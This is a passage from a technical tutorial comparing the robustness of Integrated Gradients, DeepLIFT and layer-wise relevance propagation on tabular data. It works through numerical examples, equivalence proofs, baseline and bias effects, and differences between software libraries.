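# Comparing the robustness of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation on tabular data

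## What is compared, and what a ranking of methods claims

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Each gives every input feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Analysts use these scores to check a model before deploying it, or to tell a customer why a bank turned them down. Robustness matters for both uses. A method is robust if its scores barely change when a trivial change to the input leaves the predicted class the same.

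The robustness ranking of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation on tabular data differs between datasets. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, found that Integrated Gradients was on average the least robust of the three on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They cautioned that this result depends on the dataset and that Integrated Gradients is not the least robust method in general.

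### One applicant, one prediction

A hypothetical loan applicant earns €42,000 a year, owes €18,000, has been in their current job for two years, and rents their home. The bank has a table of past borrowers with a column for each of these four features and a fifth for whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the outcomes in the table. For a new applicant, the trained network produces one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.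 Suppose the applicant's logit for "default" is 1.2 and is larger than the logit for "repay".

The row must be preprocessed before it is fed to the network. Euros and years have very different scales, so analysts standardise each numerical column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If past borrowers earned €36,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €12,000, the applicant's income becomes 0.5. Debt, with a mean of €10,000 and a standard deviation of €5,000, becomes 1.6. Two years in the job, with a mean of six and a standard deviation of four, becomes −1. Housing has no natural numerical value, so one-hot encoding gives it one column per category (renting, owning, living with family) and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. The applicant's housing becomes (1, 0, 0), which brings the four features to six input columns. Vascotto and colleagues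 prepared their datasets in the same way.

An attribution is the vector of scores that a method gives for one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines each score as one feature's contribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. The baseline is needed because blaming a cause means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. If the baseline is zero in every column, and the network's default logit is 0.1 for the baseline and 1.2 for the input being explained, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT divide the difference of 1.1 among the features. One possible result is +0.9 for debt, +0.4 for years in the job, −0.3 for income and +0.1 for housing, where a positive number pushes towards "default".

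Zero in a standardised column is the average, so the all-zero baseline represents a person with average income, average debt, average time in the job, and no housing of any kind. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, similarly note that when analysts code categories as integers and 0 stands for one of them, it cannot also mean "missing". Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice. They point out that any baseline is also a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a feature that happens to have the baseline value from one that is absent. An applicant who earns exactly the average, €36,000, would get a score of zero for income, however heavily the network weighs income. The same is true of LRP, which has no baseline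 to set but can be read as using zero implicitly.

Changing the baseline would change the attribution. If the baseline were a typical borrower who repaid, with an income of €54,000, the applicant's income would be low instead of slightly high, and its score could well turn from negative to positive. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) do not count this reversal as a failure, because different baselines correspond to different questions. They use the term "failure" only for studies that leave the baseline unstated or present the resulting scores as the only correct ones.

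### Robustness, repeatability and faithfulness

Suppose the applicant's debt rises from €18,000 to €18,100 and the network still predicts "default". The method is robust for this applicant if debt keeps a score near 0.9 and the other scores stay close to where they were, but not if years in the job moves to the top and debt drops to third place. In practice, researchers make many slightly altered copies of the input, called its neighbourhood, and average over them. They discard copies for which the predicted class changes, because an attribution for "repay" explains a different output and should look different.

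Repeatability is whether an applicant's scores stay the same when the analyst reruns the whole procedure on unchanged data. They should stay the same if the trained network and the baseline are fixed, because none of the three methods contains a random step. They may change if the analyst retrains the network from other starting weights or draws the baseline at random from past borrowers.

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network relies on. A simple check is to reset the applicant's debt to the baseline value and see how the default logit changes. A fall of roughly 0.9 supports the score for debt. If the logit hardly moves, the score is misleading, even if every altered copy of the applicant gets the same score.

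Robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that returned the same four numbers for every applicant would be perfectly robust and explain nothing. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) make this point about constant explanations in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes it about a method that gives all features equal scores. Yeh and colleagues also showed that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs usually makes it both less sensitive to small changes and more faithful, so robustness need not come at the expense of faithfulness. A ranking by robustness is therefore useful, but it is not a ranking by quality. There is also no single agreed ranking by faithfulness to put beside it, because different measures of faithfulness can put the same two explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among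 Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

Papers use these words inconsistently, so anyone comparing them has to check what the researchers changed instead of relying on the label. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, test the same three methods and report both "stability" and "robustness". Their stability measure is the overlap in top features between runs under identical conditions, which is repeatability. They use "robustness" for resistance to an adversary who trains a biased model to produce misleading explanations. Sarpong and Commey use "stability" for measures of how an attribution reacts to a changed input. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that researchers use "sensitivity" and "robustness"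 for much the same idea, and "stability" for dependence on a method's own settings. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, probably have the clearest vocabulary: "continuity" for similar explanations of similar inputs, "consistency" for identical explanations of identical inputs, and "correctness" for faithfulness.

### Feature order and method ranking

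Sorting the applicant's features by absolute score gives the feature order: debt, years in the job, income, housing. This order applies only to one applicant, one network and one method. The method ranking sorts Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP by robustness, usually averaged over many applicants.

Rankings of features and rankings of methods are easy to confuse because researchers often use the first to produce the second. Vascotto and colleagues score robustness by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. They apply it to the feature rankings of an input and its altered copies, then compare the methods by their average scores.

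Disagreement between methods also doesn't show which one is more robust. Integrated Gradients might rank debt first for the applicant while LRP ranks income first, and both rankings could stay the same under every small change. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median Spearman correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

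### What "more robust" leaves unsaid

"DeepLIFT is more robust than Integrated Gradients" sounds like a statement about two methods. It is incomplete until someone supplies five other things.

A ranking of methods depends partly on the data. The Adult result is an average over 1,000 test records, and Vascotto and colleagues had already removed strongly correlated columns from the table. Integrated Gradients could still have been the most robust of the three methods for many individual records.

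The result also came from only one of the three networks they trained on Adult. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scores partly measure the weaknesses of the network rather than those of the attribution method. Their evidence is from images. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half of the altered copies, and noise of 0.06 did so in 85%. When an input is that close to a change of class, its attributions may well be unstable under any method. Comparing methods on the same network removes this problem only to the extent that the network's weaknesses affect all the methods equally, and there is no general reason why they should.

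A comparison also depends on the settings, since each method's name covers a family of procedures. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and a number of steps, DeepLIFT needs a baseline, and LRP needs a rule for passing scores from layer to layer. Haug and colleagues tried six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on five tabular datasets. The choice of baseline strongly affected all four methods. No baseline was best everywhere, and two often barely outperformed a random one, if at all. The researchers measured how far the model's performance fell after they masked the highest-scoring features, which is closer to testing faithfulness than robustness, and they limit their conclusions to their own experiment. Still, a study that gives Integrated Gradients one baseline and DeepLIFT another is comparing baselines as well as methods.

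The meaning of a "slight" change is also open. Adding €100 of debt is a slight change, but moving from renting to owning is a change of category and can't be made smaller. Income and debt also tend to rise together, so adding noise to each column separately may produce some copies that resemble nobody in the bank's records. Copies that still resemble the observed data are called on-manifold. In a follow-up paper, *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note that how the neighbourhood is generated can strongly influence the robustness score, even without an adversary.

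The last choice is the measure of similarity between two attributions, which alone can reverse a ranking. The table shows invented scores from methods A and B for the loan applicant and one altered copy.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, applicant | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A, altered copy | −0.45 | 1.30 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| B, applicant | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
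| B, altered copy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Method A keeps its feature order, so its Spearman correlation is 1. Method B reverses its order and scores −1. But the straight-line distance between each method's two attributions is 0.56 for A and only 0.08 for B, because B's scores were nearly equal to begin with and hardly changed. A is more robust by feature order but less robust by distance. The right measure depends on the use. A bank that must tell applicants their two main reasons for refusal cares about the order, while an analyst who feeds the scores into a further calculation cares about the values.

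### How far a ranking reaches

Suppose the bank settles all five points and finds DeepLIFT more robust than Integrated Gradients on its loan data. The narrowest claim is that this holds for the network it tested. The bank can support that claim better by testing the methods on more applicants, without needing a second network. If the bank is going to use this network, it doesn't need a broader claim.

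A claim about the dataset also covers other networks that the bank might train on the same records, such as one with different starting weights or more layers. Results from one network may not hold for the others. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ inside. Integrated Gradients gives both the same attribution, because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. DeepLIFT and LRP work backwards layer by layer and can give the two networks different attributions. Their robustness could therefore change after retraining even if no prediction did, and only tests on several trained networks would reveal the change.

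The widest claim is about tabular data in general, including tables that nobody has tested yet. For this claim, each dataset counts as one observation, however many rows it contains, so the 1,000 test records from Adult count once and a study of eight datasets has eight observations. Those eight are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the tables that companies and hospitals hold, since researchers tend to pick public, familiar datasets. Sarpong and Commey warn that what holds for one type of data, such as images, does not necessarily hold for another, and the caveat about Adult extends this warning to differences between tables. In their follow-up paper, Vascotto and colleagues used DeepLIFT as their only method for neural networks because it had behaved more consistently in preliminary experiments. That is a sensible way to choose a component for a larger system, but it is weak evidence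 for a general ranking.

Even a well-supported general claim about the three methods might not hold for the bank's network. Integrated Gradients could be the least robust of the three on most tables but the most robust on that network. The bank can check by measuring the robustness of all three there.

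## How to compute the three attributions

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP all multiply a feature's value, or its distance from the baseline, by some kind of slope, but they compute that slope differently. A network's gradient gives the ordinary slope for each feature, which is the rate at which the output rises when that feature alone rises by a tiny amount. Multiplying each of these slopes by the feature's value gives the simplest attribution of this kind, gradient times input.

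Gradient times input fails where the network is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT avoid this failure, but LRP under its epsilon rule also gives $x$ a score of zero.

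A network with two features and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1),\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(u+x_2-1)$$

All weights are 1. The −1 in each unit is its bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the input, the first unit's sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so $u=1$, and the second unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so $y=1$. At the baseline both sums are −1 and both units output 0. (A real classifier has no ReLU on its logit, but $y$ could pass unchanged into one.)

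### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

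In the worked network, the line consists of the points $(2\alpha,\alpha)$. The first unit switches on at $\alpha=1/2$, and from there $u=2\alpha-1$. The second unit's sum is then $(2\alpha-1)+\alpha-1=3\alpha-2$, which turns positive at $\alpha=2/3$. The output's slope with respect to each feature is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so each slope averages 1/3 along the line. The scores are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 for $x_2$, which add up to 1, the full change in the output.

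Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With four steps, two of the four points lie beyond 2/3, so the average slope is 1/2 and the scores are (1, 1/2), which add up to 1.5 instead of 1. With 20 steps, the scores are (0.70, 0.35) and the total is 1.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network. They advise checking the total against $f(x)-f(x')$ and adding steps if the two disagree. This check catches most mistakes, but it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out in the total.

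The biases get no score. They still affect the result, because they determine where on the line each unit switches on.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare two points instead of following a line. They run the network once on the baseline and once on the input. For every unit $k$ they record how much its weighted sum changed, $\Delta z_k$, and how much its output changed, $\Delta a_k$. Their Rescale rule takes $\Delta a_k/\Delta z_k$ as the unit's slope. Working backwards from the output, where the multiplier is 1, each feature or unit $j$ gets the multiplier

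$$m_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\Delta a_k}{\Delta z_k}\,m_k$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. A feature's score is its distance from the baseline times its multiplier, $(x_i-x'_i)\,m_i$.

In the worked network, the second unit's sum goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1/2, which is the multiplier of both $u$ and $x_2$. The first unit's sum and output change by the same amounts as the second's, so its slope is also 1/2, and the multiplier of $x_1$ is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The scores are 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 for $x_1$ and 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for $x_2$.

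These scores also add up to the change in the output, a property Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. A bias is the same at the input and at the baseline, so it drops out of $\Delta z$ and gets no score. It still affects the slope $\Delta a/\Delta z$, because it determines where the two sums lie relative to the kink. When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient instead of this ratio.

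DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can miss features that cancel each other out. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit for predicting heart attacks, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1-x_2)$. Chest pain sets $x_1$ to 1, and pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely, sets $x_2$ to 1. With both present, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0, the same as at an all-zero baseline. Rescale, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the epsilon rule all give both features a score of zero. Across the fully connected networks tested, the paper reports that on average 49% of neurons take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect.

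DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, addresses this problem. It splits $\Delta z$ into the contributions that raise the sum, $\Delta z^+$, and those that lower it, $\Delta z^-$. It then measures the effect of the increases twice, once before the decreases and once after them, and averages the two. With $g$ for the activation function and $z'$ for the sum at the baseline,

$$\Delta a^+=\tfrac12\big[g(z'+\Delta z^+)-g(z')\big]+\tfrac12\big[g(z'+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-g(z'+\Delta z^-)\big]$$

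and $\Delta a^-$ follows by swapping the plus and minus signs in the superscripts. Chest pain on its own lifts the output by 0.9. Once the other symptom is present it lifts it by nothing, so its score is 0.45, and the other symptom gets −0.45. Dejl and colleagues consider even this an underestimate. In the worked network nothing lowers either sum, so RevealCancel gives the same (1/2, 1/2) as Rescale.

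It is debatable whether RevealCancel's answers are better in general. For a network that outputs the smaller of two features, with a zero baseline, Rescale and Integrated Gradients give all the credit to the smaller feature, while RevealCancel splits it equally. Shrikumar and colleagues call the one-sided answer misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues, comparing Integrated Gradients with another method that splits the credit equally, consider the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

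### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides up the output itself, not its difference from a baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output unit a relevance equal to $f(x)$. Each unit then passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. Under the epsilon rule, input $j$ receives

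$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the input's value, $z_k$ is the unit's sum including its bias, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero.

With $\epsilon=0$, the second unit of the worked network has relevance 1 and a sum of 1, to which $u$ contributes 1, $x_2$ contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1. So $u$ and $x_2$ receive 1 each and the bias receives −1. The first unit now has relevance 1 to pass on. Its sum is also 1, with 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from the bias, so $x_1$ receives 2 and the bias receives −1. The attribution for $(x_1, x_2)$ is therefore (2, 1).

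These scores add up to 3, while the output is 1. The two biases received the remaining −2. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes the bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1. Since this "bias neuron" has no inputs, its relevance goes no further. According to Bach and colleagues, with $\epsilon=0$ a unit's real inputs together receive $R_k(1-b_k/z_k)$, where $b_k$ is the bias. In the worked network, that doubles the relevance at each unit. LRP satisfies completeness only if the network has no biases or one counts the biases' share, although Sarpong and Commey write that it does so by construction.

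A larger $\epsilon$ absorbs some relevance too. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the scores in the worked example fall to about (1.65, 0.91). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses $\epsilon=0.1$ at every layer and notes that it reduces propagation through units with small sums, which makes the scores smoother.

The gamma rule, a later addition, favours positive contributions by enlarging every positive weight by a factor of $1+\gamma$:

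$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)+b_k+\gamma b_k^+}\,R_k$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if positive and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the bias. With $\gamma=0.25$, all weights in the worked network become 1.25 and the negative biases stay at −1. The second unit's denominator is 1.25 + 1.25 − 1 = 1.5, so $u$ and $x_2$ each receive 1.25/1.5 ≈ 0.83. The first unit's denominator is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so $x_1$ receives 2.5/1.5 × 0.83 ≈ 1.39. The biases' share shrinks from −2 to −1.22.

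*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) points out that as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the rule becomes the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive weights. The scores in the worked example then approach (1/2, 1/2), which happen to match DeepLIFT's.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum of scores | Biases' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | none |
| DeepLIFT, either rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | none |
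| LRP, $\epsilon=0$ | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3 | −2 |
| LRP, $\gamma=0.25$ | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.22 | −1.22 |

The gamma rule needs care on tabular data. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) notes that the simple version above assumes positive inputs. Standardised columns are negative for below-average values. Suppose two features both equal −1, with weights −1.2 and 1 and no bias. They contribute 1.2 and −1 to a sum of 0.2, and the epsilon rule with a tiny $\epsilon$ splits a relevance of 0.2 into 1.2 and −1. The simple gamma rule with $\gamma=0.25$ enlarges only the positive weight, which here produces the negative contribution. The denominator becomes 1.2 − 1.25 = −0.05, and the scores become −4.8 and 5.0. Both have the wrong sign and are far too large in magnitude. A generalised version of the rule enlarges positive contributions whatever the sign of the input,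 and gives 0.6 and −0.4.

### When the methods coincide

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale and LRP with $\epsilon$ tending to 0 all equal gradient times input when the explained output is the logit of a ReLU network without biases and the baseline is zero.

We can prove this by scaling the input by a positive factor $\alpha$. Every sum in the first layer then scales by $\alpha$ and keeps its sign, so no ReLU switches on or off, and the layer's outputs scale by $\alpha$ too. The same holds in every later layer. Therefore $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$, and the same units are active at every point between the baseline and the input.

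For Integrated Gradients, this means that the gradient is constant along the line, so its average is the gradient at $x$ and the score is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. A single step is enough to compute the score exactly.

For DeepLIFT, every sum and every output is 0 at the baseline, so $\Delta a_k/\Delta z_k=a_k/z_k$. This ratio is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off, which is the slope of the ReLU. The multipliers therefore follow the chain rule, so $m_i$ is the gradient and the score is again $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

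For LRP, the claim is that every unit has relevance $R_k=a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. It holds at the logit, whose relevance is its own value. If it holds in one layer, then

$$\frac{R_k}{z_k}=\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}$$

because $a_k/z_k$ is the slope of the ReLU. The layer below therefore receives

$$R_j=a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}=a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

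so the claim holds there too, and at the input layer it reads $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The only exceptions are inputs that put a unit exactly on its kink, where the gradient is undefined.

Without its biases, the worked network outputs 3 for the input (2, 1), and all three methods give the attributions (2, 1). On any such network, the methods give the same attributions as each other for the input and for every altered copy, so they are equally robust under any measure of similarity. Any difference a study finds in this setting comes from the implementation.

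*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves the part about Integrated Gradients for a wider class of networks, where scaling the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. For these networks, one forward and one backward pass replace the sum over steps.

Ancona and colleagues established the links to LRP and DeepLIFT by writing both methods as modified gradients. Epsilon-LRP is gradient times input with each activation's slope replaced by $a/z$. DeepLIFT Rescale is the gradient times the distance from the baseline, with each slope replaced by $\Delta a/\Delta z$. Two equivalences follow:

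- If all activations are ReLUs, epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input, with or without biases.
- If the network has no biases and its activations pass through the origin, as ReLU and tanh do, epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT Rescale with a zero baseline.

The proof for LRP assumes $\epsilon$ is negligible and keeps the bias in the denominator. Ancona and colleagues also show that all these methods give the same attributions for a linear model.

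In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) state that DeepLIFT Rescale is equivalent to gradient times input, but they omit the conditions under which this holds. It does not hold for the worked network, where DeepLIFT gives (1/2, 1/2) and gradient times input gives (2, 1).

### What separates them

Biases are the most common cause of disagreement, because most networks have them. In a ReLU network, epsilon-LRP depends only on the gradient at the input, so it gives (2, 1) for the worked network with or without biases. Adding the biases shrinks the Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scores, because the output then changes by 1 instead of 3.

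Biases also make epsilon-LRP scores jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$. As $x$ rises past 10, its gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to about 10 and the bias's score drops from 0 to −10, although the output barely changes. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give $x$ a score of $x-10$, which rises continuously from 0. The gamma rule also removes the jump, but with $\gamma=0.25$ the score initially rises about five times as fast as the output. How often altered copies cross such kinks varies between datasets, which is one reason the ranking of methods can reverse.

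The choice of baseline affects Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT but not LRP. If the baseline for the network in the worked example moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output at the baseline is still 0, but $x_2$ no longer differs from its baseline value. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT then both give (1, 0), while LRP still gives (2, 1).

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can differ when a network has more than one layer. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that DeepLIFT Rescale equals Integrated Gradients within a single layer, and describes it as a layer-wise Integrated Gradients. The framework requires a differentiable network, so the paper uses softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, to analyze ReLU networks.

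For networks with one hidden layer, the result holds without that condition. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, a unit's sum changes at a constant rate, so the average slope of its activation is $\Delta a/\Delta z$. The logit is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. DeepLIFT Rescale and exactly computed Integrated Gradients therefore agree on these networks, whatever the biases, baseline or activation function. They can differ only on networks with two or more hidden layers.

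The worked network has two ReLUs in a row and shows why DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients differ. At the second unit, DeepLIFT treats $u$ and $x_2$ as rising together from 0 to 1, so it splits the credit equally. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_2$ starts to rise at once, while $u$ stays at 0 until halfway and then rises twice as fast as $x_2$. When the output switches on, $u$ has yet to rise by 2/3 and $x_2$ by only 1/3, so Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 of the credit to $u$ and 1/3 to $x_2$.

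In practice the difference is often small. Ancona and colleagues tested the methods on image and text classifiers and found that DeepLIFT was usually a good, faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. The exception was a recurrent network whose units multiply their inputs together. DeepLIFT's scores for that network did not add up to the change in the output, and the researchers advise against using DeepLIFT on networks of this kind.

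Other activation functions mainly cause problems for LRP. The sigmoid, for example, outputs about 0.5 when its sum $z$ is near 0, so the ratio $a/z$ is about 50 at $z=0.01$ and about −50 at $z=-0.01$, while the slope at both points is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP fails to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid or softplus activations.

Tanh avoids this problem because it passes through the origin. In a network with one hidden tanh layer, no biases and a zero baseline, all three methods agree, but they no longer match gradient times input. For a single unit $\tanh(x)$ at $x=2$, each of the three gives a score of 0.96, while gradient times input gives 0.14 because the curve is nearly flat there.

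A final softmax or sigmoid also breaks the equivalence. If the worked network without biases feeds its output of 3 into a sigmoid, the probability is 0.953, compared with 0.5 at the baseline. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT split the difference of 0.453 into (0.302, 0.151). LRP splits the whole probability into (0.635, 0.318), and gradient times input gives (0.090, 0.045). All four methods rank the features in the same order because a single sigmoid multiplies both scores by a common factor. With several classes, the softmax output also depends on the other logits, so the order can change.

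Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit. They show that for a sigmoid of $x_1+x_2$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5 at the input (50, 0) but only 0.25 at (100, 100), although it contributes twice as much to the logit. Since the softmax depends only on differences between logits, they also suggest subtracting each feature's mean score over all classes. Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1, so two studies that follow the original papers can explain different outputs.

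### One name, several procedures

Integrated Gradients requires choosing how many points to use and where on the line to place them. The formula above samples the end of each interval, which gives a total of 1.2 for the example network with ten steps. Sampling the middle of each interval instead, as Shrikumar and colleagues did in their tests, gives 0.9. They got comparable results with five and ten intervals on handwritten digits, but five may not be enough for another network.

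An attribution can use one baseline or several. DeepExplainer, the DeepLIFT-based method in the SHAP software library, averages the scores over a set of background samples. Deng and colleagues see an advantage in this because no single baseline can dominate the attribution. Averaging the scores gives a different result from using the average sample as the only baseline. On the worked network, DeepLIFT gives (1/2, 1/2) with baseline (0, 0) and (1, 0) with baseline (1, 1), for an average attribution of (3/4, 1/4). With the average baseline (1/2, 1/2), it gives (2/3, 1/3).

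Of the three methods, LRP leaves the analyst the most choices. Besides the epsilon and gamma rules, there is a rule from Bach and colleagues with two parameters, alpha and beta, that weight positive and negative contributions separately. Bach and colleagues require $\alpha+\beta=1$, whereas Deng and colleagues write the same rule with $\alpha-\beta=1$, so a reported beta is hard to interpret without the formula. Analysts also mix rules within one network, and Sarpong and Commey cite work in which such mixtures were more faithful than any single rule. Sarpong and Commey use the gamma rule in the upper layers, while the Julia-XAI package documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, lists the rule with $\epsilon=0$ as the common choice for those layers.

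The parameter values matter too. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) reports that faithfulness fell on 1,000 ImageNet photographs when gamma was too low or beta too high.

Software packages also differ in how they treat biases. The formulas in Julia-XAI's overview keep the bias in the denominator. *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, a guide to the R package innsight, warns that the scores only approximately add up to the output because the bias absorbs some relevance. Zennit, a PyTorch library, keeps biases by default but can set them to zero. According to its guide, *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, people mostly use this option to ignore biases in linear layers.

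Ignoring the biases has a large effect. In the worked network, the second unit would divide its relevance of 1 equally between $u$ and $x_2$, and $u$ would pass all of its half to $x_1$. The attribution would be (1/2, 1/2) instead of (2, 1).

The treatment of biases also decides whether LRP can distinguish two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

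which have equal outputs for every input. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. They report that LRP's scores differ between the two networks as well. That fits a version that ignores biases, which gives the same two answers as DeepLIFT. With the biases in the denominator and a negligible $\epsilon$, LRP equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both. Retraining can therefore change this version of LRP only if it changes the function itself.

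An analyst can use the example network to test an unfamiliar library by entering the network's weights and biases, selecting the epsilon rule with a tiny $\epsilon$, and computing the attributions for the input (2, 1). If the result is (2, 1), the library includes the biases in the denominator. If it is (1/2, 1/2), the library either ignores the biases or redistributes their share to the features.

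The test is worth running on Captum, a PyTorch library, and iNNvestigate, a library for Keras models. According to Captum's *LRP* page, the rules are chosen layer by layer, and the code was partly inspired by the work of Ancona and colleagues. Their formula keeps the bias, so Captum will probably return (2, 1). iNNvestigate offers variants of its rules with the suffix "IB", for "ignore bias". In *Relevances not conserved in A1B0, W2, Bounded*, the user Shreyas911 reported that the library's rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ did not conserve relevance between layers. The user could reproduce its output by putting the bias only in the denominator, and found that the "IB" variant came somewhat closer to conserving relevance.

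## How to measure robustness on tabular data

An input's robustness score depends on how the analyst alters the input to make nearby copies and how they compare the copies' attributions with the original's.

### Altering the input

The simplest scheme adds independent noise to every numerical column and occasionally switches a category. Vascotto and colleagues write it as

$$\tilde x_{num}=x_{num}+\delta,\quad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\qquad\qquad \tilde x_{cat}=\mathrm{flip}(x_{cat})\ \text{with probability}\ \gamma_{cat}$$

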